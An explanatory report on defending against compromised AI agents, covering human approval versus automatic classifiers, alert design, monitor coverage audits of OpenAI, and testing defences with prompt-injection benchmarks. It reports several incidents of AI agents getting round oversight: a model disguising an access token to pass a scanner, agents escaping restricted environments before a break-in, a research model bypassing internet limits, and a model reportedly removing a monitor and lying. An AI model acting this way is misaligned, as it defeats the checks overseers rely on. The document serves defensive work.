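| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If auto mode and the people both had to approve a command before it could run, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Those six were about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed.

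The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. With the costs used above, a reviewer who blocks 17% of dangerous commands is worth asking when the probability of harm is between about 0.6% and 2.2%, and one who blocks 5% is never worth asking.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the study to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by clicking "approve". They also lacked the task knowledge that is often the reason for asking a person. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

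The comparison is also limited because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode did far worse on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues wrote. Anthropic's study also gives no false positive rate for either side, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. For the decline, Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the vendor chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. People who had answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others in some other way.

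The study had enough testers that chance isn't a serious worry. The true rate for similar people is probably between 12% and 16%, and modest biases wouldn't close the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The study is good evidence that a stream of routine prompts protects poorly against obvious danger, but much weaker evidence about how well a trained reviewer would do with three well-explained alerts a day.

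Anthropic's figures from real use are consistent with this. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. A plan is a larger decision, it comes up less often, and the user usually has an opinion about it.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or set Claude Code to stop prompting them about a shell command.

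The company also compared sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

### Whether official guidance conflicts with the study

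Three months before the study, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended more human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the other five, advises operators to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval. It recommends checkpoints where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. An agent's request to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person approves it.

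The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise, a compromised agent would decide whether anyone checks its work. On August 11, four days after Anthropic published the study, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to keep a person involved.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from how often people are asked to approve actions. The guidance covers a few important actions, while Anthropic's users answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would leave few high-impact actions to approve. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, the systems that customers depend on.

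The commands in the study were dangerous enough to need human approval under the guidance, but people approved most of them. Requiring approval therefore achieves little if the request looks like the 50 before it. The guidance includes no measurements of how well reviewers perform, so it can't show how much protection approval provides.

Asking a reviewer about all outbound traffic would create this problem, because a coding agent may contact outside hosts hundreds of times a day. An operator can still serve the purpose of the advice by using a rule to approve downloads from known hosts and asking a person only when an agent tries to send data somewhere new.

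For moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, and for high stakes they add a human. In Anthropic's test, the human would have added almost nothing to the classifier. The guidance and the study are compatible if the automatic check runs first and a person can't approve an action it has blocked. Human approval is worth adding only if the reviewer gets few requests, enough information and time to think.

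Some companies already divide the work this way. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three of Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, turns off auto mode and checks every tool call when he works on production systems. Engineers at two other companies use auto mode for coding but review messages or comments before they go to colleagues. One of them had earlier built a filter that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their accounts are evidence that the arrangement is workable, but not of how many attacks it stops.

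### Handing a session back to its user

A system can also call a person based on the session as a whole. Auto mode does this after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Three blocks in a row usually mean that the agent is stuck or keeps trying to do the same forbidden thing. If auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at random, the chance that any given three in a row would all be blocked would be less than one in ten million. The limit of 20 catches problems spread over a long session, though at that rate false alarms alone would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions on average.

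The counts limit how long an agent can keep trying, but they don't guarantee that a person will step in before harm is done. In Anthropic's March test, auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions. If each of three attempts independently had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 43% of the time. For irreversible actions, an operator may want to ask a reviewer after a single block.

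The handover also gives the decision to a reviewer who may have worse judgment than the software. In the August study, testers had approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. They were not told that auto mode objected, and a warning might have made them more careful. The operator should therefore show the user which actions were blocked and why, instead of just going back to ordinary prompts. Handovers are more likely late in a long session, when the testers did worst.

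OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that acts without waiting for a set number of blocks. OpenAI built it after problems with an internal model that could work on one task for very long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked the model because its work contained an access token, and the model disguised the token to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, even though the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

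The monitor examines the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a security boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and can let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with the new safeguards. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity, but it published no counts. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt less often.

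The user is a good judge of whether an action belongs to the task, but also wants the task finished. In the token case, the model had told its user that it was getting around the scanner. An operator can let users resume a session when it is unclear whether the agent strayed from the task, but require someone outside the project to decide when the agent has breached a security boundary.

### Authority to stop and a default on timeout

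On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the monitoring system's alert. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after that acknowledgement, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI, quoted by NDTV, said that the run "did not stop automatically as expected" and that this caused confusion about whether to stop it.

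Detection had worked and a person had responded, but no decision had taken effect. Acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has received it, but colleagues may think someone is dealing with the problem.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described a time limit. If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The limit applies to the highest-priority alerts, so it may not have covered the September alert. It also relies on people to carry out the pause, so the deadline can pass without the activity being paused.

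An operator can avoid this by settling five things before an incident:

- who is on duty, and who takes over if that person doesn't answer
- which actions, sessions and runs the person on duty may stop without asking anyone else
- how long they have, counted from the alert and not from the acknowledgement
- what the system does by itself when the time runs out
- who checks that the stop worked, and who may restart the agent.

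The right default when no reviewer answers in time depends on the action. The choice is again between allowing and blocking, so the earlier threshold applies. With the costs used above, the system should block the action if the probability of harm is more than about 2%. An upload to an unknown host can stay on hold until the request expires, but it may be better to allow the restart of a failing service.

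Whether the system allows or blocks unanswered requests matters even with a good reviewer. Suppose the reviewer who catches 90% of attacks misses the deadline for 30% of requests. If the system allows unanswered actions, the share of attacks stopped falls to 63%, and the upper limit for useful review drops from 15.8% to 4.9%. If the system blocks them, the share stopped rises to 93%, but 30% of harmless requests are also blocked, which adds almost $60 to the average cost of a review when attacks are rare.

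OpenAI has since moved part of the decision to software by letting its monitors send stop orders to Control Room themselves, as Raj notes. A person then reviews a run that has already stopped, so a misunderstanding on the night shift wastes computing time instead of leaving the agent running.

### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer with the authority to act may still lack relevant facts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, a month before OpenAI's on-call staff underestimated the port sweep, another internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. An alert that included those findings would have made the sweep look less like an isolated oddity.

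For case B, the reviewer could receive this alert once the system has held the comment:

| Part of the alert | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Discard the comment, or release it to the ticket |
| Current state | The comment is on hold, nobody outside the company has seen it, and the session is paused |
| Authorised task | Answer one customer's question about a late delivery (source: support system) |
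| What the agent did | Read 40 customer records between 14:00:10 and 14:01:30, of which one belongs to the customer in the ticket |
| Why the system held it | The comment contains data about 40 customers, and an outsider can read it |
| Text from outside the company | The ticket contains an instruction to copy customer records (untrusted; open to read) |
| Related events | Other tickets from the same sender, and other sessions that opened this ticket |
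| Not yet known | Whether the agent has sent the records anywhere else |
| If you release it | The outsider can copy the data, and the company can't get it back |
| If you discard it | The customer waits for a reply from a member of staff |
| Deadline | 14:11:42; with no decision, the system discards the comment and calls the security lead |

The alert starts with the decision, because a reviewer under pressure may not read to the end. It describes the effect of the action, whereas the prompts in Anthropic's study showed only a command. Like a well-designed log, it identifies what the agent read without copying customers' data.

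The source of each statement in the alert matters as much as its content. The task description comes from the support system, which the agent can't change. The ticket's text comes from the outsider, so the alert labels it as untrusted. If the operator includes the agent's explanation, it needs the same label, because a compromised agent may repeat the attacker's reasons in confident, sensible language.

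For A7, the alert would go to the developer and show that the archive contains a credentials file, that the agent has never contacted the host before, and that the task was to repair a test. The full command can appear below these facts. A developer who knows the project should need only a few seconds to answer.

The developer's answer should apply only to the action in the alert. Releasing one upload doesn't give the agent permission to make others. The alert shouldn't offer a "don't ask again" button, because a lasting permission is a new rule and needs the same checks as any other.

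## Testing whether the defence works

Every part of a defence can pass its own test while attacks still succeed. A detector may flag an upload correctly but a minute too late, or an agent may run in an environment that nobody connected to the monitor. The operator therefore has to test the whole system, in roughly this order:

1. Measure what share of agent activity the system records and checks.
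2. Replay ordinary work and count the false alarms.
3. Run attacks that the rules' authors haven't seen.
4. Let testers study the defence and adapt to it.
5. Rehearse containment and escalation with the people on duty.
6. Run new rules without enforcement before switching them on.

In an October 2026 guide, NIST, the NSA and CISA urge operators to test controls and stage attacks on them before deployment, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

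### Measures for a whole session

The miss rate and the false positive rate usually describe single events. An operator also needs to measure what happened to the session and to the people supervising it.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection per session | Compromised sessions with at least one flag, divided by all compromised sessions |
| Detection before harm | Compromised sessions that the system stopped before the harmful effect, divided by all compromised sessions |
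| Time from first sign to stop | Time from the first recorded sign of compromise until the agent can do no more harm |
| Alerts per reviewer-hour | Alerts sent to people, divided by the hours those people are on duty |
| Ordinary tasks completed | Share of harmless tasks that agents finish, with and without the defence |

In a hypothetical example, testers stage ten attacks modelled on case A. They switch containment off so every attack runs to completion, and count what the detector flags.

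| Harmful action | Seconds after the first | Sessions in which the detector flags it | Would a stop eight seconds later prevent the upload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a credentials file | 0 | 3 of 10 | Yes |
| Pack it into an archive | 5 | 7 of 10 | No |
| Upload the archive | 11 | 10 of 10 | No |
| Delete the archive | 14 | 10 of 10 | No |
| Read a second credentials file | 20 | 10 of 10 | No |

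The detector flags 40 of the 50 harmful actions and at least one action in every session. But if the system needs eight seconds to stop a session after a flag, it prevents only three of the ten exfiltrations. A rule that holds every upload to a new host would flag only 10 of the 50 actions but prevent all ten exfiltrations, because each upload waits for a decision.

### Measuring coverage

A better detector would have made no difference to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, as the company acknowledged in October.

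To measure coverage, the operator needs a count of agent activity from a source other than the monitor, such as the gateway's log of model requests. Comparing that count with the monitor's verdicts gives the share of activity that the monitor checked. The operator should calculate this share separately for each environment, since a high average can hide an environment with no monitoring.

The most detailed public example is an audit of OpenAI by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the researchers had access to the company's code and the monitor's configuration, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on July 21.

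An estimated 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Responses API was eligible for monitoring. For Codex, the company's coding agent, the estimate was 99.2%.

Eligible traffic is traffic that OpenAI intended to send to a monitor. As Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) explains, errors, bugs or heavy load could still prevent a check. The evaluators estimated that the monitor had missed about 10% of eligible Codex traffic between May and July because it skipped one type of event. If 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible and the monitor checked 90% of that, it checked about 89% of all Codex traffic. The 10% estimate is uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it. OpenAI's staff had already found the problem with the skipped events, and they fixed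 it during the audit.

The 75% to 94% range also leaves out agents on a separate research service, whose size the evaluators couldn't determine. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, adds that when the audit began, the monitor didn't cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. The monitor could therefore have covered well under 75% of everything OpenAI's agents did.

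Some of the findings were reassuring. OpenAI showed the evaluators figures suggesting that the monitor failed on fewer than 0.2% of the requests it received. The monitor also received nearly all of the agent's context.

Coverage, the share of traffic that is monitored, limits every later result. If attacks are spread evenly across all traffic, a detector that catches 95% of the attacks it checks would catch at most 71% of all attacks at 75% coverage, and 89% at 94% coverage. Attacks may be more common in unmonitored environments, because those environments may also have weaker restrictions.

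METR recommends that developers count all model use, compare the count with the monitor's logs, and require explicit approval for any unmonitored request, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI has since expanded the system to cover all internal Codex traffic, and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The audit did not assess the expanded system, so the wider coverage remains OpenAI's own claim.

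Checks can come too late even when they cover everything. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for Codex and its most advanced training runs. Checks at that interval could interrupt an intrusion that lasts days, but case A is over in less than three minutes.

### Replaying ordinary work

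To count false alarms, the operator runs the detector over recorded sessions from normal weeks, and a person reads everything it flags. The recordings should include unusual but legitimate work, such as a database test that needs a password or a support agent writing to every customer about a recall.

The result also predicts the reviewers' workload. At five minutes per alert, one reviewer can handle 12 an hour. If the system sends 15 an hour, 24 alerts are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift, and a new one waits two hours for review. Too many false alarms therefore lengthen the time between the first sign of compromise and stopping the agent.

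A replay uses actions the agent has already taken, so it can't be used to measure how many tasks the agent would still complete after the defence blocks an action. To measure that, the operator has to run the same tasks live, several times each with and without the defence, because an agent may take a different route each time.

### Running attacks the authors haven't seen

Someone who didn't write the rules should write the attacks, and the people who wrote the rules shouldn't see the attacks until the test is over. The attacks should use fake credentials and hosts that the company controls.

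Tests should also send attacks through several channels. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, instructions blended into legitimate-looking content succeeded in 98.7% of runs when they came in a skill, but in only 46.5% when they came through a connected tool service. The tasks in the two groups also differed, so the channel may not explain the whole gap. Still, a defence that passes a test with poisoned tool services could do much worse with poisoned skills.

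Those percentages exclude safe runs in which nothing showed that the agent had encountered the hostile text. An agent that never opens the poisoned file can't be misled by it, so such a run isn't evidence that the defence works. Across the whole benchmark, leaving out these runs and the inconclusive ones raised the attack success rate from 68.0% to 75.8%.

An agent may refuse an attack without help from the defence. Running each attack with the defence off shows how many attacks the defence had a chance to stop. A more direct test replaces the agent with a script that always makes the harmful calls. This measures the defence alone, so the result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists prompt injection.

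### How little a clean result proves

The earlier formula for "allow" rules also limits what a clean attack test proves. If the defence stops every one of n independent attacks and its true miss rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 60 clean results, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. One miss in 60 raises that upper bound to about 8%.

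At a 5% miss rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts gets through at least once 64% of the time.

The formula requires independent attacks, and ten wordings of one attack aren't independent. If the defence stops the first because a rule covers that kind of upload, it will probably stop the other nine for the same reason. Sixty clean results from six attacks, each worded ten ways, could therefore provide little more evidence than six clean results, for which the exact bound is 39%.

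Usually the versions are only partly alike. A common approximation for the effective number of tests is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of versions of each attack and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With n = 60, k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the test is worth about 11 independent attacks, and the bound is about 24%.

Zhou and colleagues' 328 cases come from 76 tasks, so they calculate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs. If a defence stopped all 328 attacks, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.9% with every case treated as independent, but 3.9% with only the 76 tasks counted.

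Repeating the same attack shows how much an agent's behaviour varies, but it provides no evidence about other attacks. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If every attack in the test uploads a file, the result doesn't bound the miss rate for public comments like the one in case B.

### What two benchmarks cover

An operator who uses a public benchmark doesn't have to write every attack. AGENTS4D, by Zhou and colleagues, covers different things from SkillsSafety, the 155-case benchmark on which Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry.

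| | AGENTS4D | SkillsSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Work the agent does | Tasks with many files, sometimes with web, mail and messaging services | Coding tasks |
| Where attacks enter | User message, file, web page, skill, memory or tool service | Skills, files that go with them, and memory |
| Judges safety and task completion separately | Yes | Yes |

SkillsSafety is a reasonable test for a coding agent that installs outside skills. But it has no attacks through web pages, tool services or the user's message, and nothing in it resembles case B. AGENTS4D is broader, but each test case has only one attacker using one channel. The attacker writes the text in advance and can't change it during the run. Every run starts in a fresh environment, so an agent can't pass a hidden instruction from one session to the next, although some test cases start with poisoned memory.

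Zhou and colleagues ran each case once per configuration and tested no added defence. They counted a run as unsafe if the agent attempted a forbidden action or caused the harm. An operator who uses the cases to test a gateway should record attempts and effects separately, because a blocked attempt is a success for the defence.

The choice of benchmark can change the result as much as the choice of defence. With ClawSentry protecting Codex and GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded in 12.50% of SkillsSafety cases. Wang and colleagues report that, with the same combination, 2.61% of the concealed attacks succeeded in a third benchmark, SkillInject.

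An average score can also hide weakness against particular types of attack. Without a defence, agents in SkillsSafety did much worse on attacks that exploited misplaced trust or excessive permissions than on those that exploited how code runs. Operators should ask for results by type of attack, and write their own test cases for several attackers at once, sessions that last for days and groups of agents that share messages.

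### Letting testers adapt

A real attacker may learn how the defence works and change an attack that fails. Some testers should therefore get the rules, the thresholds, the verdict on each attempt and a fixed amount of time in an isolated copy of the system.

Testers' results don't give a miss rate, because they choose each attempt using what they learned from the last. A report is more informative if it says how many attempts and hours they needed for their first success, and how much harm it would have done. After fixing the weakness, the operator should ask for new attacks as well as repeating the old one, because even a narrow patch would stop the old one.

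If the testers find nothing, they may not be good enough. The operator can check this by leaving a known weakness in the test copy. If the testers miss it, their results don't show that the rest is secure.

Models can do some of the testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuous tests in which teams of the company's strongest models try to escape its isolated research systems. Models can run tests far more often than people can, but related models may overlook the same weakness, so people and other companies' models should also take part.

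### Rehearsing containment and escalation

OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its current monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI believes this would have given its responders enough time to intervene.

The replay is evidence that the monitors can now detect that incident. But OpenAI ran it without published outside validation, and had expanded the monitors after learning what happened. The replay also couldn't test whether people would have acted on the alert. OpenAI's staff failed to do so after the port sweep in June.

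The September incident is a better test of the response because it was real. The monitors flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff then took two and a half hours to stop the run. That was nearly nine-tenths of the total delay, so faster detection would have helped very little.

A rehearsal can find such delays before an attack does. The operator stages a harmless version of case A, without warning the people on duty, and records when:

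- the first sign appears in the logs
- the system raises an alert
- a person opens it
- someone gives the order to stop
- the agent, its programs and its scheduled jobs have all stopped.

The operator should run some rehearsals at night, with the first person on call not answering. In others, the operator should switch off the monitor or the service that sends stop orders, to check that the system falls back to its planned default. The operator should report the slowest response time as well as the median, since the median can be two minutes even if one response in ten takes three hours.

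### Trying rules before enforcing them

A new rule should first run on live traffic without blocking anything, while a person reads its matches. This can reveal legitimate work that the recordings didn't contain. The 3/n bound applies here too, so if a rule raises no false alarms in a week, the true average could still be as high as three a week.

During the trial, the rule doesn't protect anything. If the harm is serious and hard to undo, as with the public comment in case B, holding matching events for human review from the start is better. When the trial ends, the operator can enforce the rule on a small share of sessions first, because only a live block shows how agents respond to being blocked.

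### When to test again

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or framework for the agent | Ordinary work and attacks |
| New model reviewer | Thresholds, ordinary work and attacks |
| New tool or data source | Coverage, and attacks that use the tool or enter through the source |
| New type of task | Ordinary work, and attacks suited to the task |
| New rule, exception or threshold | Trial without enforcement, and all earlier attacks |
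| New gateway or log format | Coverage and containment |
| New on-call team | Rehearsal of escalation |

The framework belongs in the table because Zhou and colleagues found that no framework was safest with every model. Hermes had the lowest attack success rate with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while OpenClaw had the lowest with the other three models. A result for one combination of framework and model therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

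Attackers also change their methods when the operator has changed nothing, so some tests should run on a schedule. Between tests, people or a stronger reviewer can examine a random sample of the activity that the detector didn't flag. OpenAI does this with 5% of the traffic that its first layer clears, although traffic from Codex and OpenAI's most advanced training runs goes straight to the second layer. If a 5% sample contained three harmful events, the best estimate would be 60 harmful events in all the unflagged traffic, with a plausible range of about 12 to 175. This estimate would leave out any harm that the second reviewer didn't recognise.

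### Evidence to demand

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* advises companies to test agents on their own workflows and to require documented failure rates, approval thresholds, audit logs and rollback procedures. For a defence against compromised agents, a buyer should ask for:

- the share of all agent activity that the system checked last month, and where the total came from
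- false alarms and completed tasks on the buyer's own work
- the number of independent attacks, with the share of sessions stopped before harm for each type
- what the testers knew about the defence, and how many attempts they had
- the median and slowest times from the last unannounced rehearsal
- the date of each test, with the versions of the model, framework, tools and rules
- the known weaknesses, and the name of whoever checked the fixes.

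The last item matters even after an outside audit. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report and let OpenAI redact sensitive details. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.
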